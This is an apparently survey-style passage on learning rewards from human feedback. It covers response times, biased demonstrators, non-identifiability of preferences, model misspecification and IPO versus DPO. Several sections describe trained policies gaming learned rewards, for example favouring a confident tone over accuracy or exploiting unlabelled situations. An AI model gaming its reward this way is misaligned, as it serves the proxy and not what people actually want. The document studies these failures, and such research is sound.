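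### Learning rewards from simulated times

Li and colleagues use the ratio to estimate the reward. For each pair of options, they divide the average choice by the average time, then fit a linear regression that predicts these ratios from the options' features. They use this estimate in an algorithm that collects a person's choices among a fixed list of options until a time budget runs out, then selects the option with the highest estimated reward. In simulations based on three real-world datasets, the algorithm selected the wrong option less often when it used times as well as choices.

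Averaging requires several answers to the same question. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, adapt the idea to datasets with one timed choice per pair. A neural network can predict the mean time t for a pair from the times for similar pairs. With a = 1, the obvious next step is to fit the reward difference r so that r·t matches the choice Y, but any error in t then goes straight into r. Their method instead minimises the average of

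(Y − (T − t)·r₀ − r·t)²

where r₀ is a rough first estimate of the reward difference, usually fitted to the choices alone. If r₀ and r are both correct, t cancels out. What remains is Y − r·T, which averages zero under the diffusion model however wrong t is. Small errors in t and r₀ therefore have only a second-order effect on the result.

Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, the error of an estimate based only on choices grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their estimate, which also uses response times, grows only polynomially. In one experiment, they used random neural networks as true rewards and simulated 2,000 timed choices. At a = 0.5, adding response times cut the mean squared error of the learned reward from 13.1 to 9.3. At a = 2.5, where choices are more consistent and so less informative, it cut the error from 20.2 to 10.1.

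They also measured regret, the true reward lost by picking whichever of two new options has the higher learned reward. Regret fell by 15% at the lower boundary and 18% at the higher one, much less than the error did. This makes sense because picking between two options only requires knowing their order, and response times mainly improve the estimated distances. The method also reduced error and regret on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 generated images. In that test, however, an existing scoring model served as the true reward, and the diffusion model simulated both the choices and the response times.

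These experiments show how well the methods work if people behave as the diffusion model predicts. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) makes a weaker assumption, that faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences within a group of similar comparisons, such as those made by one annotator. The method sorts each group by response time and trains the reward model to give faster comparisons larger reward gaps. A comparison that is alone in its group contributes the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

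They first tested this on 50 simulated comparisons, split into five groups with different response speeds. When a diffusion model generated the times, using them raised the correlation between the true and learned sizes of reward gaps from 0.50 to 0.56, and accuracy on new comparisons from 76.3% to 77.7%. But when the researchers ignored the groups and ranked all the times together, the correlation fell to 0.33, lower than without any times.

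### Results with real response times

The evidence from real people is mixed. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of language-model responses annotated by 227 people. They grouped the comparisons by annotator and text length, and trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on one annotation per pair. The table shows averages over 30 runs on MultiPref comparisons held back from training and on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models.

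| Evidence of preference strength | MultiPref accuracy | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 70.9% | 52.6% |
| Random rankings | 72.2% | 47.7% |
| Response times | 72.4% | 47.2% |

Ranking by real response times improved accuracy on MultiPref only as much as random ranking did, and on RewardBench 2 it did worse than ignoring time. The ranking method can work, since using agreement between annotators instead of time raised the RewardBench 2 score to 55.6%. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the times were misleading because they included the time annotators spent rating several qualities and justifying their answers. They have not tested this explanation on a dataset with a simpler procedure. Their method also discards ties, which made up 26% of the annotations, although a tie is direct evidence that two responses are close.

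Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, had more success with choices about food. Their data came from 42 people who chose between two pairs of foods, knowing that they would receive a random item from the pair they chose. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on most of the participants, then gave it a few choices by people left out of training and tested how well it predicted their other choices. Including response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 examples, and from 58.1% to 60.5% with four. People can take in foods much faster than two long answers, which may be why response times were more informative here than in MultiPref.

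In a simulation with artificial people, adding response times raised GPT-2's accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5% for people unlike those in the training data, but lowered it from 92.5% to 90.5% for people like them. Sun and colleagues also prove that a simplified transformer trained on choices alone will mispredict some new people even with unlimited examples. They attribute this to choices revealing only the direction of a preference. But the proof depends on the transformer applying one fixed linear rule to an average of the examples. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which the paper assumes, the frequencies of unlimited choices reveal preference strength, so a different architecture could in principle recover it.

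### What else makes people slow

Reading can take much longer than deciding. With a = 1 and drifts of 3 and 6, the mean decision times are 0.33 and 0.17. If reading adds 2 units to both and the analyst doesn't subtract them, the estimated drifts are almost the same, at 0.43 and 0.46. Li and colleagues subtract a constant non-decision time that they assume is known for each person, though they report that not knowing it made little difference in their simulations. Sawarni and colleagues prove that a small error in this constant has only a second-order effect, but acknowledge that non-decision time may depend on the text. Kaufmann and colleagues sort texts into eight length bands and compare times within each band. Sun and colleagues' theory leaves out reading time.

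Distraction produces a few very long response times, which especially harm methods that use averages. If an annotator makes nine choices in 2 seconds each and takes a two-minute phone call during the tenth, the mean time rises from 2 seconds to nearly 14, and the estimated preference shrinks to about a seventh of its size. Sawarni and colleagues cap very long times in part of their analysis. Kaufmann and colleagues use only the order of the times and, for the MultiPref data, rank comparisons two at a time, so one extreme time can distort at most one ranking.

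Annotators also differ in speed and caution. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by learning from one person at a time, and Kaufmann and colleagues avoid it by never comparing times across annotators. Sawarni and colleagues assume that everyone shares the same reward function. Sun and colleagues average the response times of people they treat as having the same preferences, which reduces noise but hides any differences between those people.

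None of these methods can distinguish Xing's "hard because hidden" comparisons from "hard because close" ones. Both can produce slow, evenly split choices, which in the diffusion model indicate a small difference in reward. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest grouping texts by complexity, but this would help only if the groups reflected what makes each comparison hard.

This confusion could make a reward easier to game. If annotators notice a confident tone at once but need minutes to check a fact, a method that treats fast responses as strong preferences will give tone a larger reward than correctness. A policy trained on that reward would earn more by sounding more confident at the expense of accuracy. This is a prediction from how the methods work, and none of the four studies tested it.

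### From response times to a trained policy

None of the four studies trained a policy on a reward learned from response times, so none measured whether such a reward is harder to game. Li and colleagues went only as far as picking the best option from a list. Sawarni and colleagues went only as far as picking the better of two options. They sketch a way to train a policy directly on timed choices, but leave it for future work.

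Kaufmann and colleagues trained policies on three simulated robots and a driving task, but they took preference strength from the simulator's score for each attempt. The policies generally improved when the reward model used this information, although the differences were often within the margin of error. Like Whitfill and Slocum's experiment with a gold reward model, this is evidence that it helps to know how much better one option is than another, but it doesn't show that human hesitation can provide that information.

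An experiment that did use response times would have to match the policies on KL divergence, because rewards fitted with and without times differ in scale. A reward fitted to the ratio of choices to times has gaps of v/a, while one fitted to choices alone has gaps of 2av. With a = 2, the time-based gaps are an eighth as large. In the three-answer example, response times also wouldn't correct the score of answer C, which annotators hardly ever saw. They improve the estimates for pairs that people have compared, and help with other responses only as far as the reward model generalises correctly.

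### Pauses and backtracking in demonstrations

People who demonstrate a task also hesitate, for instance by stopping at a junction or reversing out of a dead end. The Boltzmann formula for demonstrations has no separate term for hesitation. It treats a pause as a decision to stay put, so if many people stop at the same corner, the fitted reward for being at that corner goes up. The fitted reward for the dead end can also go up, even if the demonstrator regretted going there.

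Yu, Fang and colleagues studied whether observers can supply the missing information. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024), 18 people watched a robot make tea and repeatedly estimated how much of the task it had completed, from 0 to 100. Another 18 used the same scale to rate how well it was doing. In one recording the robot failed to pick up a stirrer, made the stirring motion without it, then went back for it. Progress estimates levelled off or fell during the wasted movement and recovered afterwards, ending at 94.1, compared with 91.5 for a flawless run. Quality ratings ended at 82.0 for the recording with the mistake and 95.1 for the flawless run. When the robot dropped the cup at the start and carried on without it, the average progress estimate ended at 23.4, but the average quality rating ended at 91.0.

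These results show that people can recognise unproductive steps and recoveries when asked. The researchers collected explicit ratings and did not analyse timing as evidence of preference, so the results don't show that an algorithm could infer the same thing from pauses. The researchers also had 40 passers-by operate a robot arm to put a topping on ice cream. Yu and colleagues attribute the inefficiency of these demonstrations partly to trouble with the remote control and partly to people trying things out. Either could cause a pause or a reversal even when the person had no doubt about what they wanted.

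## When biased demonstrations tell more than optimal ones

Some mistakes come from clumsy controls and have little to do with what a demonstrator wants. Others depend on the person's goals, such as planning too few steps ahead, counting on luck, or taking a small reward now instead of a larger one later. These biases are systematic, so an analyst who understands them can correct for them. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, claim that a biased demonstrator can even reveal more about the reward than one who behaves perfectly, provided that the analyst models the bias correctly. They also found that an analyst who gets the bias wrong can end up worse informed than someone who never saw the demonstration.

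### Biases as changes to a planning equation

The Bellman equation describes perfect behaviour. It defines the value V of a situation s as the most reward a person can expect from there on:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)), with the sum over next situations s′

Here P is the probability that action a leads to s′, r is the reward for that step, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. An optimal demonstrator always takes the action with the highest value. Chan and colleagues created eight kinds of biased demonstrator by changing one part of the equation at a time.

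| Bias | Change to the equation |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | A softer choice in place of the maximum, with β setting how often the best action wins |
| Illusion of control | P raised to the power n and rescaled, so that likely outcomes look more certain when n is above 1 |
| Optimism or pessimism | P multiplied by e^(ω(r + γV)) and rescaled, so that good outcomes look more likely when ω is positive |
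| Prospect bias | Gains shrunk to log(1 + r), and losses to −c · log(1 + \|r\|) |
| Extremal bias | More weight on the most intense moment than on the total |
| Short-sighted discounting | A lower γ |
| Short planning horizon | Only the next h steps counted |
| Hyperbolic discounting | r + V divided by 1 + kV |

Chan and colleagues simulated all the demonstrators because experimenters can't assign a bias to a real person or check an inferred reward against what that person wants.

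### What the demonstrations revealed

The first test used 20 random decision problems, each with ten situations and two actions. Three situations carried unknown rewards with four possible values each, which makes 64 candidate reward functions. The analyst knew the bias and its exact strength, watched the demonstrator for 3, 15 or 30 steps, and applied Bayes' rule to every candidate:

P(θ | ξ) = P(ξ | θ) · P(θ) / Σ P(ξ | θ′) · P(θ′)

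where θ is a candidate reward and ξ is the observed behaviour. Chan and colleagues scored the result by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the analyst ends up giving to the true reward. An analyst who is certain of the right answer scores 0. One who still considers all 64 candidates equally likely scores 4.16.

Seven of the eight biases, all but prospect bias, made demonstrations more informative than optimal ones at some strength. The advantage grew the longer the analyst watched. After 30 steps, the most informative demonstrators were optimists with ω = 3.16, followed by those with the illusion-of-control parameter n set to 0.1, then Boltzmann-rational ones with β = 10. Setting n to 0.1 makes a 90–10 chance look like 55–45, which is the opposite of an illusion of control.

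The differences were statistically clear, but the test compared optimal behaviour with only the best strength of each bias. It shows that biases can be informative, but gives little evidence about how informative a typical biased person is. Many bias strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. The experiment also didn't optimise a policy against the inferred rewards.

Results were similar on a five-by-five grid of ice, where each move had a 20% chance of slipping sideways. Falling into a hole gave a reward of -10, and two goal squares each gave a reward between 0 and 4. In one layout, an optimal walker always takes a detour around a hole to reach a goal worth 4, whether the nearer goal is worth 1 or 0. A walker who plans only five steps ahead goes to the nearer goal if it is worth 1 and ignores it if it is worth 0, so that walker's path shows which value the goal has. An optimistic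 walker can also reveal more than an optimal one. At certain squares, the optimal walker backs away from a hole regardless of which goal is worth more, whereas the optimist risks the hole and heads for the better goal.

The third test was a simulated driving task. A driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, which contains two slower cars, while staying close to a target speed. The analyst doesn't know which of four weights the driver puts on speed. Chan and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the driver planned and treated seven steps as rational driving.

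| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity of inferred and true reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Four equally likely weights give a log loss of 1.386, so watching the most far-sighted driver taught the analyst almost nothing. That driver merged in much the same way whatever the weight on speed. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead revealed their preference through their short-sightedness, because they merged when they cared little about speed but left the road to overtake the car in front when they cared a lot.

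The log losses suggest that this signal was simple. If two of the four weights send a driver off the road, the log loss should be 0.693, and if only one does, it should be 0.824. These values almost exactly match the results for three and five steps. The whole advantage in this task may therefore come from one visible difference in behaviour, which is whether the driver leaves the road.

The last two columns come from a second inference method, which Chan and colleagues applied to a single true reward. Similarity measures how closely the inferred and true weights point in the same direction, with 1 a perfect match. To calculate the return, they optimised a trajectory against the inferred reward and scored it on the true one, where 1 is the best possible score and 0 is the score for driving straight on at constant speed. This is the only step in the study that optimises behaviour against a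 learned reward, and its results are less consistent than those for inference. The most accurate reward didn't give the highest return, and a reward with a similarity of only 0.350 still earned 0.856. The method also started its search from the true weights, which real analysts don't know.

### Why optimal behaviour can hide the reward

Chan and colleagues explain these results with mutual information:

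I(θ; d(θ)) = H(θ) − H(θ | d(θ))

Here d(θ) is the policy of a demonstrator whose reward is θ, and H measures uncertainty. The mutual information between θ and d(θ) is how much knowing the policy reduces the analyst's uncertainty about the reward. This is the most the analyst can learn about the reward from that demonstrator, however long they watch. It is zero if every candidate reward leads to the same policy. A bias helps when it makes behaviour vary more with the reward.

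Chan and colleagues' first proposition is that the information gap between biased and optimal demonstrations can be as large as possible. Suppose one action always gives a reward of θ, a positive number, and all other actions give none. An optimal person takes the rewarded action whatever θ is, so their behaviour reveals nothing about its size. Someone who used a different pattern of actions for each θ, like a code, would reveal it completely. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this demonstrator is contrived.

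The second proposition replaces the code with ordinary Boltzmann noise. One action gives a reward of θ, a positive integer, and the other gives 0. An optimal person always takes the first action, whatever θ is. At β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational person takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 95% if it is 3, so the exact frequency identifies θ. This is the same argument as the earlier one about noisy comparisons, and it has the same limits. The analyst must know β and needs a great many observations to distinguish large values of θ.

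Even if an optimal demonstrator behaves the same way whatever the reward, a system still needs to know the reward, because copying the behaviour stops working when circumstances change. Suppose the first action now gives a reward of 0, while the second gives θ with probability 0.4 and −1 otherwise. The second action's expected reward is −0.2 if θ is 1 and 0.2 if θ is 2, so the better action depends on θ. The old Boltzmann-rational behaviour gives evidence about θ, but the old optimal behaviour does not. Chan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It matters for gaming because optimisation often takes a policy into situations that demonstrators never faced, where only the learned reward can guide it.

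### When the analyst mistakes bias for noise

The standard approach treats every departure from optimal behaviour as Boltzmann noise. When Chan and colleagues did this with biased demonstrators, inference was so poor that ignoring the demonstrations and keeping the initial probabilities would have been better. Using the wrong model of the demonstrator mattered far more than which bias the demonstrator had.

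Evidence can do harm when an analyst misunderstands how a choice was made. Suppose a walker can go to a nearby square worth 1 or a distant one that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 4. The walker is too short-sighted to consider the distant square, so they always choose the nearby one. An analyst who knows this learns nothing from the choice and keeps both possibilities at 50%, for a log loss of 0.69. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann noise with β = 1 reasons that the walker would rarely pass up a reward of 4, and lowers the probability of that reward to 6%. This raises the log loss, averaged over the two possibilities, to 1.43. Seeing the same choice again lowers the probability to 0.4%, so more data make the analyst more confident in a conclusion the data don't support.

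In the driving task, such a mistake could lead to gaming. An analyst who assumes the driver on the verge is rational has to explain why leaving the road was worthwhile, and may conclude that the driver hardly minds it. A system trained on the inferred reward would lose little by leaving the road, so it could do so even though it plans far enough ahead to stay on it. Chan and colleagues found that misspecification badly damaged inference in this task, but they didn't train a system on the resulting rewards.

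Approximate models of the bias recovered much of the loss. An analyst who assumed the right type of bias at the wrong strength often did better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. For short-sighted demonstrators, even the wrong type could help. Assuming heavy discounting when the person had a short planning horizon, or the reverse, still led to better reward inference than assuming noise. These comparisons show that a rough model of a bias beats no model of it, but not that a rough model is enough to make biased people more informative than optimal ones. Chan and colleagues say that takes a precise model.

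They also suggest training people to behave short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task. The analyst would then know the bias because the instructions specified it, though people may not follow the instructions exactly.

### Why behaviour cannot identify the bias

An analyst who doesn't know the bias can't learn it from the demonstrations without further assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The analyst sees only the resulting policy π = p(R), and for any reward, some planner produces exactly that policy.

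Three explanations always fit:

- The person wants nothing and would behave this way whatever the reward.
- The person wants to take exactly the actions they take, and does so perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid exactly those actions, and fails every time.

If a sensible explanation of someone's behaviour is that they pursue R with a certain planner, the same behaviour also fits a person who wants −R and is irrational in the opposite way. A system trained on the second reward in the list would only copy the person, mistakes included, whereas one trained on the negative of the true reward would do the worst thing possible by the true reward.

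Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the opposite case with a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and matches a bet from Bob. Perhaps she wants the money and judges from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants Bob to win, to flatter him, and judges from his confidence that he has the only hand that could beat hers. The two explanations give her exactly opposite rewards. Watching her in other games would help us decide between them, but only because we already make assumptions about how people think.

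More observation doesn't solve the general problem, because the proof already assumes the analyst knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Even then, any policy a system follows would do badly under some reward that fits the behaviour, losing at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Since every explanation generates the person's behaviour, none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. Each of the three explanations in the list adds only a line or two of code to such a description, so all three are nearly as short as possible. The mirror image adds only two minus signs to the original, so it is about as short. These results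 hold for any reasonable programming language.

The sensible explanation is probably longer than the three in the list, though Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture. It would be longer because it has to state how strong each bias is in each setting. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others want and what counts as reasonable. A reward-learning method also needs such assumptions, whether the demonstrations are clean or biased. One example is the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal.

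### How accurate the model has to be

No model of human behaviour is exact, so the value of biased demonstrations depends on whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) first shows that they can cause large ones. When actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, a model can match a person's real behaviour almost exactly and still lead to a squared error in the reward more than half as large as the maximum possible. The proof changes the person's probabilities only at the exact actions in the dataset, which barely changes the behaviour overall but affects every action the analyst sees. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice.

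Their positive result rules out cases like this. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as the reward parameters change, by at least a fixed amount c. Roughly, once a rising reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Then, on average over datasets,

(inferred reward − true reward)² ≤ (2/c) · KL(real behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour)

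The KL divergence measures the error in the model, averaged over the situations the person actually visits. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error in the reward parameters. The limit is not very informative if c is close to zero, and Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that breaks the condition. In their experiments with gridworlds and a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the model didn't cause large errors in the reward. One experiment used demonstrations from real people.

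However, a learned reward can be accurate and still be unsafe to optimise. Hong and colleagues measured the distance between rewards and didn't try to bound the loss in performance, because in some environments small differences between rewards cause large losses. An optimiser searching for high learned reward could find those differences.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) set out to identify every kind of error that the standard models of behaviour tolerate. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) explain the result in *Supervised Reward Inference*: a wrong model of behaviour almost always gives a wrong reward. Assuming Boltzmann noise leads to the right optimal policies only if the person takes optimal actions more often than any others, which is true of a careless but unbiased person but not of the short-sighted walker. *Quantifying the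 Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) extends this analysis to the conditions under which the inferred reward is at least close to the true one.

### Fitting the amount of noise

An analyst can supply the missing assumptions by watching people pursue goals the analyst already knows. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues estimated β this way in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023). In a calibration phase, they gave a person a known reward and recorded how well the person's choices followed it. Because they knew the reward, they could tell β apart from the strength of the person's preferences. They estimated β separately for demonstrations, for comparisons and for feedback in which the person chooses when to stop the robot.

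In simulated gridworlds, fitting β worked better than assuming β = 1 when people were very noisy, and did almost as well as using the true value. Ghosal and colleagues optimised policies against the average inferred reward and measured the loss in true reward, so their results cover policy performance as well as reward inference. They used exact planning in small grids, with rewards that combined a few known features.

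Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person choosing between two options picks one that is worse by 2. If the analyst assumes β = 1, the true reward gives this mistake a probability of 12%. If the analyst assumes β = 5, the probability is about 1 in 22,000, so a single slip almost rules out the true reward. A β that is too low leaves the analyst uncertain for longer. (In an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, a lower β would just produce larger rewards. Ghosal and colleagues avoided this by choosing from a fixed list of candidate rewards.)

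Fitting β also helped with some systematic biases, including short-sightedness and a focus on the most intense moment. It didn't help with optimism, and it often did much worse than knowing the true bias. This limits the practical value of Chan and colleagues' finding that optimism was the most informative bias in their random problems. That held only when the analyst had a correct model of the optimism, and adjusting the amount of noise can't recover the information without one.

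The noise level also affects which kind of feedback is worth collecting. A demonstration is a choice among many behaviours, so it is very informative when the person is skilled. When the person's choices are noisy, comparisons reveal more, because the analyst can pick an informative pair of options to compare. A learner that assumes the wrong β may therefore request the wrong kind of feedback.

Ghosal and colleagues tested the method with seven people, who gave demonstrations using deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β improved the results from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The largest gain came when the learner could choose between the two kinds of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues assigned the rewards that participants pursued, and they acknowledge that it may be hard to give someone a known goal outside a laboratory.

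### Learning the bias itself

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the whole planner with a neural network. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. To rule out the mirror image, in which the person minimises the opposite reward, they also assumed either that the analyst knows the reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. In the first case, the analyst trains the network to predict behaviour from the known rewards, then searches for the reward that best explains behaviour in new tasks. In the second, the analyst first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts it to fit the person's behaviour while inferring the rewards.

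The demonstrators were simulated agents on 14-by-14 grids. Shah and colleagues computed an optimal plan for each inferred reward and measured the true reward that plan earned as a percentage of the maximum possible.

| Demonstrator | Analyst assumes optimal behaviour | Analyst assumes Boltzmann noise | Planner learned from known rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% |
| Gives in to nearby temptations | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% |
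| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% |
| Optimal, with noise | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% |
| Gives in to temptations, with noise | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% |
| Overconfident, with noise | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% |
| Average of all 12 demonstrators | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% |

Learning the planner was safer than assuming one. When the network started from an optimal planner and was given no rewards, it averaged 86.4%. But neural networks plan imprecisely, and this lowered performance more than learning the bias raised it. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner reached 98.1%, while the two learned planners reached 86.9% and 86.2%.

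The full results also give some support to the idea that imperfect demonstrators reveal more. With a planner learned from known rewards, the average was 92.5% for the six noisy demonstrators and 86.6% for the six without noise. This is likely because the analyst saw the probability of every action in every situation, and a noisy demonstrator's probabilities show how much better one action is than another. Real demonstrations are samples from such probabilities, so they would carry less information. The comparison depends on the method, since an exact planner did about as well with an optimal demonstrator as the learned planner did with the best noisy ones.

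Armstrong and Mindermann's problem appeared when Shah and colleagues dropped the starting assumption that the person is close to optimal. Training the planner and the rewards together then recovered only 2.6% of the possible reward. Yet for optimal demonstrators, this version predicted actions in new layouts more accurately than any other, at 72.4%. The exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward but predicted only 25.7% of the actions, partly because several actions are often equally good. How accurately a model predicts people's actions is therefore a poor guide to whether a policy trained on the inferred reward will give them what they want.

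### Going directly from behaviour to reward

Schwarzer and colleagues leave out the planner and train a network to predict the reward directly from behaviour, using examples from many tasks with known rewards. The network needs no theory of how people err, as long as they err in the same way in training and in use. They prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the inferred reward approaches the average of all rewards consistent with the behaviour, weighted by their probability. On Shah and colleagues' grids, the method came close to the maximum for every kind of demonstrator.

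They also tested it on a simulated robot arm and trained policies on the inferred rewards for 5 or 10 million steps. A policy scored 1 if it reached the goal and 0 if it got no closer than at the start. In one experiment, the demonstrator reached towards the place where an object should go but never picked the object up. Policies trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true reward. Methods that imitate the demonstrator scored zero or less. The demonstrators followed scripts, so these results don't show how well the method would work with people.

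Systematic errors were easier to handle than random ones. If an arm always reaches for the mirror image of its goal, a network that has learned this can work out the goal exactly. An arm that often moves at random permanently obscures some information about its goal. This reverses the usual view that systematic error is worse because it doesn't average out, but the advantage holds only if the training data contain the same error alongside known rewards.

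The method needs a lot of such data. In the main experiments, the network learned from 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their true reward. On the harder task of picking up and placing an object, with a demonstrator who circled the wrong spot, scores fell from 0.78 to 0.02 when the network learned from only 80 tasks with 100 labelled situations each. In practice, someone would have to supply the true rewards, and if people do, the data will again contain their mistakes.

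Some policies gamed the inferred rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues trace this to labelled data that didn't cover every situation a policy might explore, so the network could give high rewards to the wrong behaviour. The three-answer example fails for the same reason. Almost no data constrain the score of answer C, so a better model of the demonstrator's bias wouldn't correct it.

Biased demonstrations also make it harder to use a common safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the demonstrators' behaviour. The penalty keeps the policy in familiar situations when people demonstrate a task well, but when they only gesture at the goal or reach for the wrong place, it holds the policy to behaviour that doesn't complete the task. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest keeping the policy near situations with reward labels instead, or labelling new situations as the policy reaches them, but leave both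 for future work.

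## Uncertain labels and disagreement as a limit on extreme rewards

The Bradley-Terry model has no finite best fit when one option always wins. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the resulting unlimited reward gaps make the KL penalty ineffective. A label that records doubt, such as a 2–1 split between annotators, makes the best-fitting reward gap finite. Uncertain data may therefore have an advantage over clean data, but this depends on whether the data record the doubt or merely contain mistakes.

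### How certainty defeats the KL penalty

Let P be the share of comparisons that A wins against B. The best-fitting reward gap is log(P / (1 − P)), and the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(gap/τ). Putting the two together gives

new odds = old odds × (P / (1 − P))^(1/τ)

| Share of comparisons A wins | Best-fitting gap | Odds multiplied by, at τ = 1 | Odds multiplied by, at τ = 0.1 |
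|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.5 | 58 |
| Two out of three | log 2 = 0.69 | 2 | 1,024 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 4 | about 1 million |
| 90% | log 9 = 2.20 | 9 | about 3.5 billion |
| Three out of three | infinite | infinite | infinite |

If B loses all three comparisons, the policy never produces it, whatever the value of τ. If it loses only two, the reward gap is finite and τ affects how often the policy produces B, though the gap can still be very large. With τ = 0.1, a soft label of 0.9 against B leaves it with about one chance in 3.5 billion if the two responses were equally likely at the start. Recording uncertainty in the labels lets the penalty take effect, but τ must still be set high enough.

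This can happen even when the true preference is uncertain. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of an option that people prefer 80% of the time. It wins all three of three comparisons about half the time, and the data then make the preference look certain. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out that datasets commonly have only two responses per prompt, which sends the Bradley-Terry gap to infinity regardless of the KL weight. With a single comparison, an 80% preference produces an infinite gap in the wrong direction one time in five.

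In practice, reward models don't assign infinite rewards, because engineers stop training early or penalise large rewards. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider this underfitting crucial to keeping the policy near its reference. DPO loses this protection because it has no separate reward model to underfit. In the paper's small tests, with three possible actions and one comparison per pair, DPO put all its probability on the overall winner at every τ tested.

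They propose a replacement called identity preference optimisation (IPO), which minimises

(h − 1/(2τ))²

where h is the change, relative to the reference policy, in the log-odds of the winner over the loser. At τ = 0.1, an option that always wins has its odds multiplied by e^5, or about 148, and one that wins two out of three by about 5. In the three-action tests, IPO stayed near the reference when τ was large. Its results on language models are uneven. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, used MT-bench, in which GPT-4 grades conversations from 1 to 10. Their model scored 6.84 before preference training, 7.40 after DPO and only 6.50 after IPO.

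### What a limit on compared pairs leaves open

Extreme gaps in reward are harmless when the reward ranks every answer correctly, but they do damage when labels are wrong and on answers that nobody compared, where the KL penalty was the only protection.

IPO doesn't restore that protection. In the three-answer example, it would fix the ratio between the probabilities of A and B but leave C's probability free. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that if people compare only two of three actions, every policy with the right ratio between those two fits perfectly, however much probability it gives the third. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same criticism and adds that real datasets almost always have too few constraints to determine the policy. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that IPO can return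 a policy whose KL divergence from the reference is unbounded.

A separate reward model scores C by generalising from the answers in its training data. Training it on softer targets may make a very large score for C less likely, because the network never learns to produce very large gaps between scores. This is a guess about how networks generalise, and none of these proofs supports it.

### Recorded doubt and random flips

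If 100 annotators compare A with B and 90 choose A, their disagreement limits the best-fitting reward gap to log 9. If annotators instead compare 100 different pairs once each and mislabel ten, the error rate is still 10%, but no pair has conflicting labels. A model large enough to memorise the labels can then fit 90 huge gaps in the right direction and ten in the wrong one. A smaller model, or one trained only briefly, has to treat similar pairs alike, so the wrong labels limit its reward gaps much as disagreement would.

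Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) show in *Iterative Data Smoothing* how much harm one label can do. Their example has three options, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. People compare option 1 with option 2 a thousand times and with option 3 once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, option 3 wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, its fitted reward is infinitely higher than option 1's, and a policy with a weak enough KL penalty always chooses option 3, which has a true reward of 0.

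Here the noise causes the overoptimisation. An annotator who never erred would have picked option 1, and the infinite reward gap would have favoured the better option. Ten annotators judging the rare pair would probably have disagreed, which would have limited the gap. The argument for uncertain data therefore supports collecting repeated or graded judgements, but gives no reason to welcome isolated errors.

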